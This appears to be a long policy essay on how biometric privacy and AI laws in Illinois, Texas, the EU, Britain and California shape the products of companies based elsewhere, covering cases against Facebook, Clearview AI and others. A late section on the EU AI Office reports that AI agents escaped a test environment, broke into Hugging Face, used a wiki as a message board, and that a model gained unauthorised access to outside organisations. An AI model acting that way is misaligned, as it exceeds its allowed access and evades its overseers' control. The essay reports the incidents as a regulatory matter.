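### When the servers are in another state

A law that binds only people and companies inside Illinois would be easy to avoid, because software can measure a face anywhere. Illinois courts presume that a state statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and the biometric act contains no provision showing that intent, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Washington Court Finds Illinois BIPA Does Not Apply Outside the State* (2022) explains. When the events in a case span several states, plaintiffs must show that those events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

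Facebook relied on this test when three Illinois users sued it in 2015. Its Tag Suggestions feature, launched in 2010, scanned the faces in uploaded photos, compared them with stored faceprints of the user's friends and suggested names. Facebook argued that it created the faceprints on servers outside Illinois. It also argued that each class member would at least have to prove where their own photos had been taken, uploaded and scanned, which would make a class action unworkable.

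The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in August 2019. Writing for the court in *Patel v. Facebook*, Ikuta (2019) noted that the Illinois legislature had discussed national corporations testing products in Chicago, so it was reasonable to infer that it meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the activity happened elsewhere. The judges did not decide whether a violation happens where a person uses Facebook, which would be Illinois, or on the server, because the class action could go ahead either way. Even if the server's location mattered, a judge could settle that point for everyone at once. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2020, and Facebook announced a settlement the same month.

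Facebook's home state, California, served mainly as the venue for the case. The lawsuits began in Illinois, and both sides agreed to move them to federal court in San Francisco. Facebook's terms of service selected California law, which had nothing comparable to the Illinois act. In 2016, Judge James Donato refused to apply that clause because it would have defeated Illinois's policy of protecting its residents. A company therefore cannot always secure its home state's law by contract, although Audible did so in Seattle.

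The act's reach is limited, however, as the Seattle rulings for Amazon and Microsoft showed. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a man who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded pictures of him. The court reasoned that the numbers Facebook calculated from a non-user's face could not identify that person, so the act did not cover them. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the opinion confusing and predicts that it will undermine many other cases if it stands, but notes that the Ninth Circuit is not usually the leading authority on Illinois law. If other courts follow the ruling, companies will have a defence when their software measures a stranger's face and finds no match.

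### Facebook's payment and the 2021 shutdown

Facebook first offered $550 million. Judge Donato thought that was too little and approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. At the minimum of $1,000 each, the roughly 6.9 million class members could have claimed $6.9 billion, more than ten times what Facebook paid. About 1.6 million people filed claims and received just under $400 each. Facebook also agreed to turn off face recognition for class members and delete their faceprints unless they gave consent.

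On 2 November 2021 Facebook, which had renamed itself Meta five days earlier, announced that it was closing its facial recognition feature worldwide and deleting more than a billion faceprints. Campaigners often credit Illinois. In the ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, a lawyer from Edelson, which represented the Facebook users, mentions the $650 million settlement together with the company's nationwide retreat from facial recognition.

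Facebook made face recognition opt-in for users around the world in September 2019, weeks after losing its appeal in the Illinois lawsuit. The timing suggests the lawsuit contributed to the change, but a federal settlement is an equally plausible cause. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion privacy settlement with Facebook that applied nationwide and required clear notice and consent before any new use of face recognition.

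Illinois explains Facebook's final shutdown of face recognition less well. By November 2021 the court had approved the settlement, which resolved the old claims and allowed the feature to continue for people who consented. The state was probably less of a threat to the feature than at any time since 2015. If Illinois had been the only problem, Facebook could have removed the feature there and kept it elsewhere, as it did in Europe in 2012 after a review by the Irish data protection regulator.

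Meta said it ended face recognition on Facebook because many people were worried about the technology's place in society and regulators had not yet produced clear rules. The company was also facing a scandal over documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, and only about a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the feature. The Illinois litigation was the most expensive of several pressures on the feature, but it probably would not have ended it worldwide on its own. Facebook's headquarters in California does not appear to have mattered, because California had not restricted the feature.

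### What Meta has brought back

Meta kept the underlying technology, and since 2021 it has used geofencing to withhold some features in Illinois. In May 2022 it turned off some face filters and avatars on its apps in Illinois and Texas. In October 2024 it announced tests of face recognition to spot fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. The tests at first excluded Illinois, Texas, Britain, the European Union and South Korea, but Meta extended them to Britain and the EU in 2025.

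In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had put a face recognition system called NameTag into the phone app for its Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses. The system was complete but inactive, and could compare faces seen by the camera with faceprints stored on the phone. The app is on more than 50 million phones, according to *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about the reporting. A Meta vice-president called the feature "purely exploratory", and the company removed the code a day after WIRED's report.

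No court had ordered Meta to remove the facial recognition code from its smart glasses app. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public pressure in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, though they work for EFF, which led the protest. Lawsuits followed in September. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a claim that Meta extracted face data from Facebook and Instagram photographs to build the system. According to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, families in Illinois and California have also sued over the unreleased software. Meta may have expected such suits, but the speed of the removal suggests that news coverage was the main cause.

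### Switching off Illinois alone

Other companies chose geofencing earlier. In 2018 Google added a feature to its Arts & Culture app that matched a user's selfie to a museum portrait, but withheld it in Illinois and Texas. Its Nest cameras could recognise familiar faces in most of the United States but not in Illinois. Sony would not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises its owners, to people in the state. Google is based in California, Sony in Japan and Ring's owner in Washington State, but all three withheld a product or feature from Illinois.

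Companies that kept operating in Illinois often added consent notices. Snap agreed in 2022 to pay $35 million over Snapchat's face filters and began showing users in Illinois a consent notice. TikTok settled a nationwide case for $92 million, with larger shares for users in Illinois. In June 2021 it changed its US privacy policy to allow it to collect faceprints and voiceprints. Google paid $100 million over the Google Photos tool that groups pictures by face, and kept offering it.

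The Illinois biometric law applies on the same terms to companies based in the state. Motorola Solutions, based in Chicago, also had to defend a suit under the act, over a face search system built on police booking photographs. Its location made it easier to sue but gave the plaintiffs no additional rights under the act.

### The larger payments in Texas

Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 that allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and none sued under it until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over a facial recognition feature it had shut down three months earlier. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, although that sum also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

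| Company | Who brought the case | Settlement | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Illinois users | $650 million | Opt-in worldwide in 2019, closed worldwide in 2021 |
| Google | Illinois residents | $100 million | Face grouping in Photos continued |
| TikTok | Users across the US | $92 million | Privacy policy now allows face data collection |
| Snap | Illinois users | $35 million | Consent notice in Illinois |
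| Meta | Texas attorney general | $1.4 billion | Feature already closed |
| Google | Texas attorney general | $1.375 billion | No new changes required |

Meta's payments came to about $50 per resident of Illinois and $45 per resident of Texas. The Texas payments changed existing products least, because the companies had already altered or closed the features. They seem to have influenced later products more, since Ring keeps its face recognition switched off in Texas.

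All these companies are based outside Texas, but the state can offer them places to invest as well as customers. When it settled, Meta said it looked forward to investing more in Texas and might build data centres there. The penalty did not drive the company away, presumably because the law applies to Texans' faces, so Meta would owe the same amount wherever it put its data centres.

### Time clocks and paperwork

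Most defendants under the Illinois act are employers whose staff clock in with a finger or hand scan, not technology companies. Critics argue that the law mainly makes such businesses produce forms. All three cases the Seventh Circuit decided together in April 2026 were against employers (Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*). In the first suit under the act to reach a jury, truck drivers won $228 million in 2022 from BNSF, a Texas railway company that had scanned their fingerprints at its Illinois yards. The judge later set the award aside, and the parties settled for $75 million.

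For employers, the objection is largely right. The act defines a written release at work as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can keep using the same time clock and require every new worker to sign. Since 2024 an electronic signature has been enough, which makes compliance even easier. Snap and TikTok also changed little more than their notices.

The objection is weaker where a product scans people who have no dealings with the company. A worker can sign a consent form, but a company has no easy way to get consent from a courier walking past a doorbell or a stranger in the background of a photograph. Without consent, it has to drop the feature, disable it in Illinois or risk a lawsuit. This explains why doorbells and cameras are the products missing from Illinois. Google's art app fits this explanation less well, because its users scanned their own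 faces and could have ticked a box to consent. Google may have judged that a free novelty was not worth any legal risk in 2018, before the courts had settled how much a violation could cost.

The employer cases may also affect products indirectly by sustaining lawyers who specialise in the act. Time-clock suits are simple, numerous and lucrative, and technology companies then face lawyers with experience of the act. Edelson, for example, represented plaintiffs against both Facebook and Clearview AI.

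### Clearview AI in Illinois

Clearview AI is a better test of the law's reach than Facebook, because most people in its database have never been its customers. It is incorporated in Delaware and based in New York. It copies photographs from public websites, calculates a faceprint from each and sells searches of those faceprints. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Its customers once included private companies such as the department store chain Macy's.

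Lawsuits followed a *New York Times* investigation in January 2020. That May, with claims under the Illinois act pending, Clearview told a court that it would close the accounts of all private customers and of everyone in Illinois. The ACLU and several Illinois groups sued in the state's own courts the same month. Their settlement in May 2022 made most of the retreat binding:

- Clearview may not give private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, apart from narrow exceptions in the act. This ban is permanent.
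- For five years it may not give access to any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police, or to any private company there.
- Illinois residents can ask it to block their faces from search results.
- For five years it must try to filter out photographs taken in Illinois or uploaded from there.

Clearview accepted the national ban as part of a bargain. It had already given up private customers, and it kept its police customers outside Illinois, who are now its main business. The ban did not follow automatically from the Illinois act. Hamilton (2026) points out in *In re Clearview AI*, a later Seventh Circuit decision, that only Illinois residents had claims under the act in a parallel class action, so the act could not have supported a nationwide order there.

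Clearview's product probably made the wider ban easier to accept. Ring can turn off a doorbell in Chicago because the doorbell stays there. Clearview can refuse a customer in Chicago, but it cannot reliably remove Chicagoans from its database, because their pictures may appear on a Florida website with no sign of where they live. A private customer in any state could therefore cause a violation by searching for an Illinois resident. This non-divisibility spread an Illinois rule to private sales across the country.

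The settlement left the database largely intact. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022), Clearview agreed to delete the faceprints it had made before it stopped selling to private customers, but it could make them again if it complied with the act or qualified for an exemption. Work for state and local agencies can be exempt, so the act restricted who could use the technology more than whose faces Clearview could scan.

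In a separate class action over the same conduct, the proposed compensation depended more on where people lived than on where Clearview was based. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so in 2023 it agreed to give the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, which the class's lawyers valued at about $52 million. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the money, residents of California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else in the United States one. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set the deal aside because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. The judges thought the unequal shares might well be reasonable, since the Illinois claims were the strongest.

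New York is Clearview's home state, but it has restrained the company less than Illinois has. Hamilton notes that Clearview extended its opt-out programme to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws made that necessary. Those states included California and Virginia, but not New York. The New York Senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but it had not become law when the court ruled. This suggests that proximity alone does not give a state influence over a company.

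### Clearview AI in Europe

European regulators fined Clearview more in total than the Illinois class was offered, but with less effect. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023, when its first fine was still unpaid, according to Fortune (2024). The Dutch authority decided in May 2024 to fine Clearview €30.5 million. The fines total €95.7 million, or roughly $105 million, nearly half of what the class's lawyers said the company was worth in January 2024.

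The Dutch authority also issued four orders that in effect require Clearview to stop its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined* (2024). Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that European data protection law did not apply to it (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)). Clearview never lodged an objection, so under Dutch procedure it can no longer appeal (VOA's *Clearview AI fined by Dutch agency for facial recognition database*). It had not paid by mid-2025, and further penalties of up to €5.1 million were building up, according to Werner (2024), *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, a compliance firm's post updated in August 2025.

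European authorities have been able to close their own market to Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned local organisations that they would be fined for using it, and the company says it serves only agencies outside the EU. But the regulators cannot easily make an American company delete its images of Europeans' faces, because American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. Some opponents have therefore turned to the people who run the company. The Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025, which could cause the managers trouble if they travel to Europe.

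Illinois has not collected much money from Clearview either, since the court threw out the class settlement before anyone was paid, but it did obtain an order that Clearview obeys. An Illinois judgment can be enforced in New York, where Clearview has its offices, unlike a Dutch fine. In this case it mattered that Clearview was based in the United States, because American courts could reach its assets and managers, but it made no difference which state its headquarters were in.

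Britain has gone furthest in testing the question in court. In May 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it had. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no power to do this. In October 2025 a higher tribunal upheld three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. It found that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which brings a foreign company under British data protection law, and that serving foreign police did not exempt it (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). It sent the case back for a decision on the fine.

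Clearview obtained permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three issues, based on a filing by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether that work falls outside British law because the customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself does the monitoring. The judges had not ruled by early December 2026.

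Clearview has argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If it cannot separate British faces from the rest, having to obey such an order would affect its customers everywhere. That effect would be far greater than the Illinois settlement's, even though Clearview has no office or customers in Britain. Even if the UK regulator wins, it will need a way to enforce the order in the United States.

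## European rules for companies based elsewhere

The European Union has about 450 million consumers but few leading AI developers. The best known is the French company Mistral, while most leading developers are American or Chinese. European rules therefore show what a government can achieve mainly through access to its market. Clearview could leave its European fines unpaid because it had no customers in the EU, whereas OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple have offices and many millions of users there.

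The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce results that people use in the EU. Some of its duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and power products such as ChatGPT. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

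### Two forecasts from 2022

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, set detailed duties for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software and medical devices, and required notices on chatbots and deepfakes. Siegmann and Anderljung examined whether companies would also apply each part to products they sold outside Europe.

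"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" argued that the EU's rules for high-risk systems were the most likely to spread, though only for some products. Medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal tools sell across borders, so a developer that has built a compliant version saves money by selling it elsewhere too. Credit scoring and government systems already differ between countries, so a single version would save little. The European Commission estimated that the rules would add 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Even 17% is much less than the cost of building a system twice, but it may be more than the cost of altering a finished system for Europe.

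In June 2022, Alex Engler made a narrower forecast in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings. Engler thought the Act's effect outside Europe would depend mainly on whether an AI system runs on a shared international platform. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on a worldwide network of users, so the company would find it hard to follow European rules for Europeans only. A supplier that builds a separate CV-screening model for each employer could easily follow them only in Europe. Engler expected such a supplier to keep inexpensive practices everywhere, such as logging a system's performance, and to drop expensive ones, such as human oversight, outside Europe.

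The two forecasts also differed on chatbots. Engler thought most websites would tell all their visitors when they are talking to a machine, because adding the notice is easy. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance that labelling would spread.

| Part of the AI Act | Spread outside the EU, according to Siegmann and Anderljung | Spread outside the EU, according to Brookings | Applies from |
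|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Likely for medical devices | Clear, but foreign companies and governments will help shape the standards | August 2028 |
| Other high-risk AI | Likely for some worker management and legal tools | Strong on international platforms, weak for local software | December 2027 |
| Notices and labels | Modest chance | Likely on websites, less certain in phone apps | August 2026 |
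| Banned uses | Small chance | Mostly confined to the EU | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Possible | Not covered | August 2025 |

The rules forecast to have the strongest effects do not apply yet. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the AI omnibus, which had become law by the end of July 2026. It delayed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

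The rules on general-purpose models do apply, but legislators added them to the 2021 proposal during the negotiations. The best evidence on whether European rules spread therefore still comes from older laws.

### What data protection law changed outside Europe

Both forecasts used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as their model of a rule that spread. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and researchers have measured some of its effects abroad.

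*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months afterwards. It counted third-party requests, which a web page makes when it loads advertisements, trackers or other material from another company's server. Websites cut these requests substantially, including those the GDPR did not bind. Some owners of those websites may have been unsure whether the law covered them, and some suppliers may have changed their services for every customer.

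Part of the effect may have been temporary. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

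The law also cost foreign companies money. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by how much they depended on European customers. Among exposed companies, profits fell by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Large technology companies were hardly affected, while small ones lost almost twice the average share of profits. These figures do not show whether customers outside Europe gained any privacy.

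Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would give customers worldwide the main rights in the GDPR, such as the right to see and delete their data. Many American newspapers instead blocked European readers, who brought them little revenue.

Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary. Because the GDPR covers how a company established in the EU handles data from anywhere, it would have protected Facebook users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook was moving the 1.5 billion users in those regions to contracts with its American parent company. Facebook's Irish base would have extended the GDPR far beyond the European market, but the company could avoid this by changing its terms of service.

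### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had not told people what data it collected, had no legal basis for using that data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI, which had no office in the EU at the time, blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it on 28 April.

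The changes OpenAI made to satisfy the authority covered three different areas:

- It published a notice, for people in Europe and elsewhere, explaining what personal data it used for training.
- It gave everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.
- It added age checks for users in Italy.

The notice was one document on a website, so publishing it for everyone took no extra work. The age checks might have put off new users, and OpenAI used them only in Italy, which had demanded them. The form was a compromise between these two approaches. Other European authorities enforce the same law, and they had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks before the service returned to Italy.

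On 25 April OpenAI also let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company had been working on this for months and that the Italian ban had not prompted it. The timing suggests that the ban at least made the feature more urgent, but does not prove that the ban caused it.

Having no European office exposed OpenAI to more regulators. Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in an EU country deals mostly with that country's regulator, while any national regulator can act against a company that has no main establishment in the EU. In February 2024 OpenAI made its new Irish company responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator took the lead. OpenAI could choose its lead European regulator, but the GDPR applied either way.

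### Britain's children's code

Britain's data protection regulator has enforced its Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the children's code, since 2 September 2021. The code covers online services that children in Britain are likely to use, wherever the provider is based. Companies must set strong privacy settings by default and should not nudge children into weakening them. A company that breaks the data protection law behind the code can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

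Large platforms changed their products in the weeks before the deadline. Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16, and YouTube did the same for videos teenagers uploaded. TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The companies made these changes in many countries at once. Google said in its announcement that some countries were introducing such rules, and that it was looking for ways to offer young people consistent products worldwide.

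*Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), by Steve Wood for a research centre at the London School of Economics, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. None of the four is based in Britain. The number of changes peaked at 42 in 2021, the year enforcement of the British code began. An even spread would have been 16 a year.

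The count relies on what the companies announced, and can give a minor setting as much weight as a major redesign. American politicians were also pressing the same companies over children's safety in 2021. The study's author and sponsors were not neutral, because the centre is a joint project with 5Rights, the charity that campaigned for the code, and Wood had been a senior official at the regulator that wrote it. Even so, the announcements clustered just before a known deadline, which is strong evidence that the code affected at least their timing.

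Britain has under 1% of the world's population, so the size of its market alone cannot explain the worldwide changes. Offering safer defaults only to British teenagers would have been technically easy, but companies would have had to explain to American parents why their children got less protection.

California, the companies' home state, passed its own version of the code in September 2022. A federal judge blocked it a year later, before it took effect, ruling that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. The British rule therefore changed settings for Californian teenagers before their own state could enforce anything similar.

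### Why some European changes stay in Europe

Children's settings spread when other changes did not, and the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), by Zach Meyers, offers an explanation based on how customers see a change. If a European rule improves a product, a company looks bad when it denies the improvement to everyone else. If the rule makes the product more annoying or less useful, the company has a reason to confine the change to Europe. Microsoft sold a version of Windows without its media player only in Europe, and Meta kept its paid, advertising-free versions of Facebook and Instagram there. Apple, by contrast, adopted the USB-C charging port worldwide.

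Meyers thinks the EU's power over technology companies is largely intact. The EU buys about 30% of the world's services imports, and Europe provides 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's. A manufacturer shut out of Europe can ship its goods elsewhere, but a digital company that leaves cannot replace its lost users this way because it can already serve everyone in other countries.

Those shares also explain why companies rarely leave. The largest fine for breaking the act's rules on general-purpose models is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that earns 22% of its revenue in Europe would lose more than seven times the 3% fine in revenue by leaving for a year. Companies have repeatedly withheld a new feature instead, which costs far less than leaving or paying the fine.

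| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main European law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Threads, Meta's rival to X | July 2023 | December 2023 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta AI, a chatbot | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

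The Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms combine data and favour their own services, affected three of these products, and privacy law affected the other two. The AI Act was not the main obstacle for any of them. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation, since a delay that annoys customers puts pressure on legislators.

All five products eventually arrived, four of them within six months and some in a different form. Meta AI launched in Europe with text chat only, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on European users' data. Outside Europe, Meta did not switch to the version that satisfied European regulators.

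Companies withheld other products for longer. In September 2024 Meta released versions of Llama, its downloadable AI model, that could interpret images. The licence excluded people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the model. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026) cites a March 2026 report that Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses with a built-in display were unavailable in Europe because of EU regulation.

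Other doubts about Europe's influence concern governments more than companies. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 essay, Stanford research scholar Mok argues that the effect is weaker for AI because many countries want models of their own, trained on their own languages. The essay presents no data on companies, and a country that exported its model to Europe would still have to follow European rules. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that few governments have copied the AI Act. It cites scholars who find the law too complex to imitate and think the EU acted before international bodies had agreed on an approach.

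### Who signed the code for general-purpose models

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Companies that do not sign must prove in another way that they comply with the law.

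Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Mistral (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was on the wrong path with AI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

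Location does not explain this pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area and sell in the same European market, but the first three signed and Meta refused. The law still applies to Meta's models.

A signature is also weak evidence that a company changed anything. Under the safety chapter, developers commit to writing a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, more than a year before the code existed. The code turned what these companies were already doing into a commitment that a regulator could check. It probably had more effect on developers that had no such framework.

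The act's disclosure rules have the clearest worldwide effect. Each developer must publish a summary of the material it used to train a model, and people outside Europe can read it too. But these rules do not require a company to change how the model behaves.

Gmeiner goes further in a thesis written in Vienna, arguing that American companies already apply European standards globally "to a meaningful degree". The thesis is a work of constitutional law on whether the US Congress could lawfully pass rules like those in the AI Act, and it includes no data from a sample of companies to test that claim. Its evidence on company behaviour is mainly press reports and the list of companies that signed the code. A company could sign the code and still keep a separate process for Europe, so the list cannot establish what American users receive.

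According to Gmeiner's thesis, a company could often meet the GDPR by adding notices and consent forms to a finished product, but the AI Act's high-risk rules cover training data and human oversight, which a developer has to address from the start. Gmeiner expects this to encourage companies to offer one worldwide version of online services, because these run on central systems, and to keep some devices out of Europe. This prediction can be tested once the high-risk rules apply.

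According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined data on 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those that mentioned the AI Act in their governance disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Many of these non-EU companies presumably sell in Europe and have to follow the act there, but mentioning it does not show that they follow it anywhere else.

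### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes its powers. The office can demand documents, test models itself or through others, and order a company to reduce risks. As a last resort it can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order, the office normally opens talks in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission may make these binding.

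So far the office has used the mildest of these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers received them, with questions about safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

The office then faced a harder case involving two American companies. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about the wiki. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

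On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

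European officials seem to have gained access to models. In spring 2026 Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected American companies first. According to Gmeiner, it could not attend a meeting the Commission had sought about the model. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped, though both companies also had commercial reasons to reassure European customers.

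The AI Office's size limits how much pressure it can put on companies. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Even without AI rules of its own, a company's home government can also weaken foreign rules by threatening the government that enforces them. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences.

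As of early December 2026, the office had not fined any developer or restricted any model. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the office may open its first formal proceedings, against both companies, in December or January.

Their outcome may depend on whether the act covers work inside a laboratory. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this places the escapes outside the Commission's reach. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests otherwise. If the lawyers are right, a market regulator can act on a model once it is on sale but not on an accident during earlier tests. Such an accident would be left to authorities where the damage occurred and in the company's home jurisdiction,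 which for both companies means California and the United States.

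## California's frontier AI bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California is the home jurisdiction that could act on an accident inside their laboratories. In 2024, two years before the escapes of summer 2026, its legislature passed SB 1047 to prepare for such accidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 is the most direct test of whether home regulation has more effect, because most of the companies it regulates work in the state. But nearly all of them also sell there, so it is hard to tell whether they respond to the law because they are based in California or because they sell there.

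### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for developers of the largest AI models, those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down promptly. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) also lists annual outside audits among the duties.

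For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million.

Although the bill came from the industry's home state, Wiener designed it as a market rule. He said that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, partly in reply to warnings that companies would leave. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would still have had to comply.

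OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. After it was amended, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's representatives in Congress also asked Newsom to reject the bill, a move that Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls unusual. A company that wants to stop a bill in its home state can seek help from politicians whose constituents it employs.

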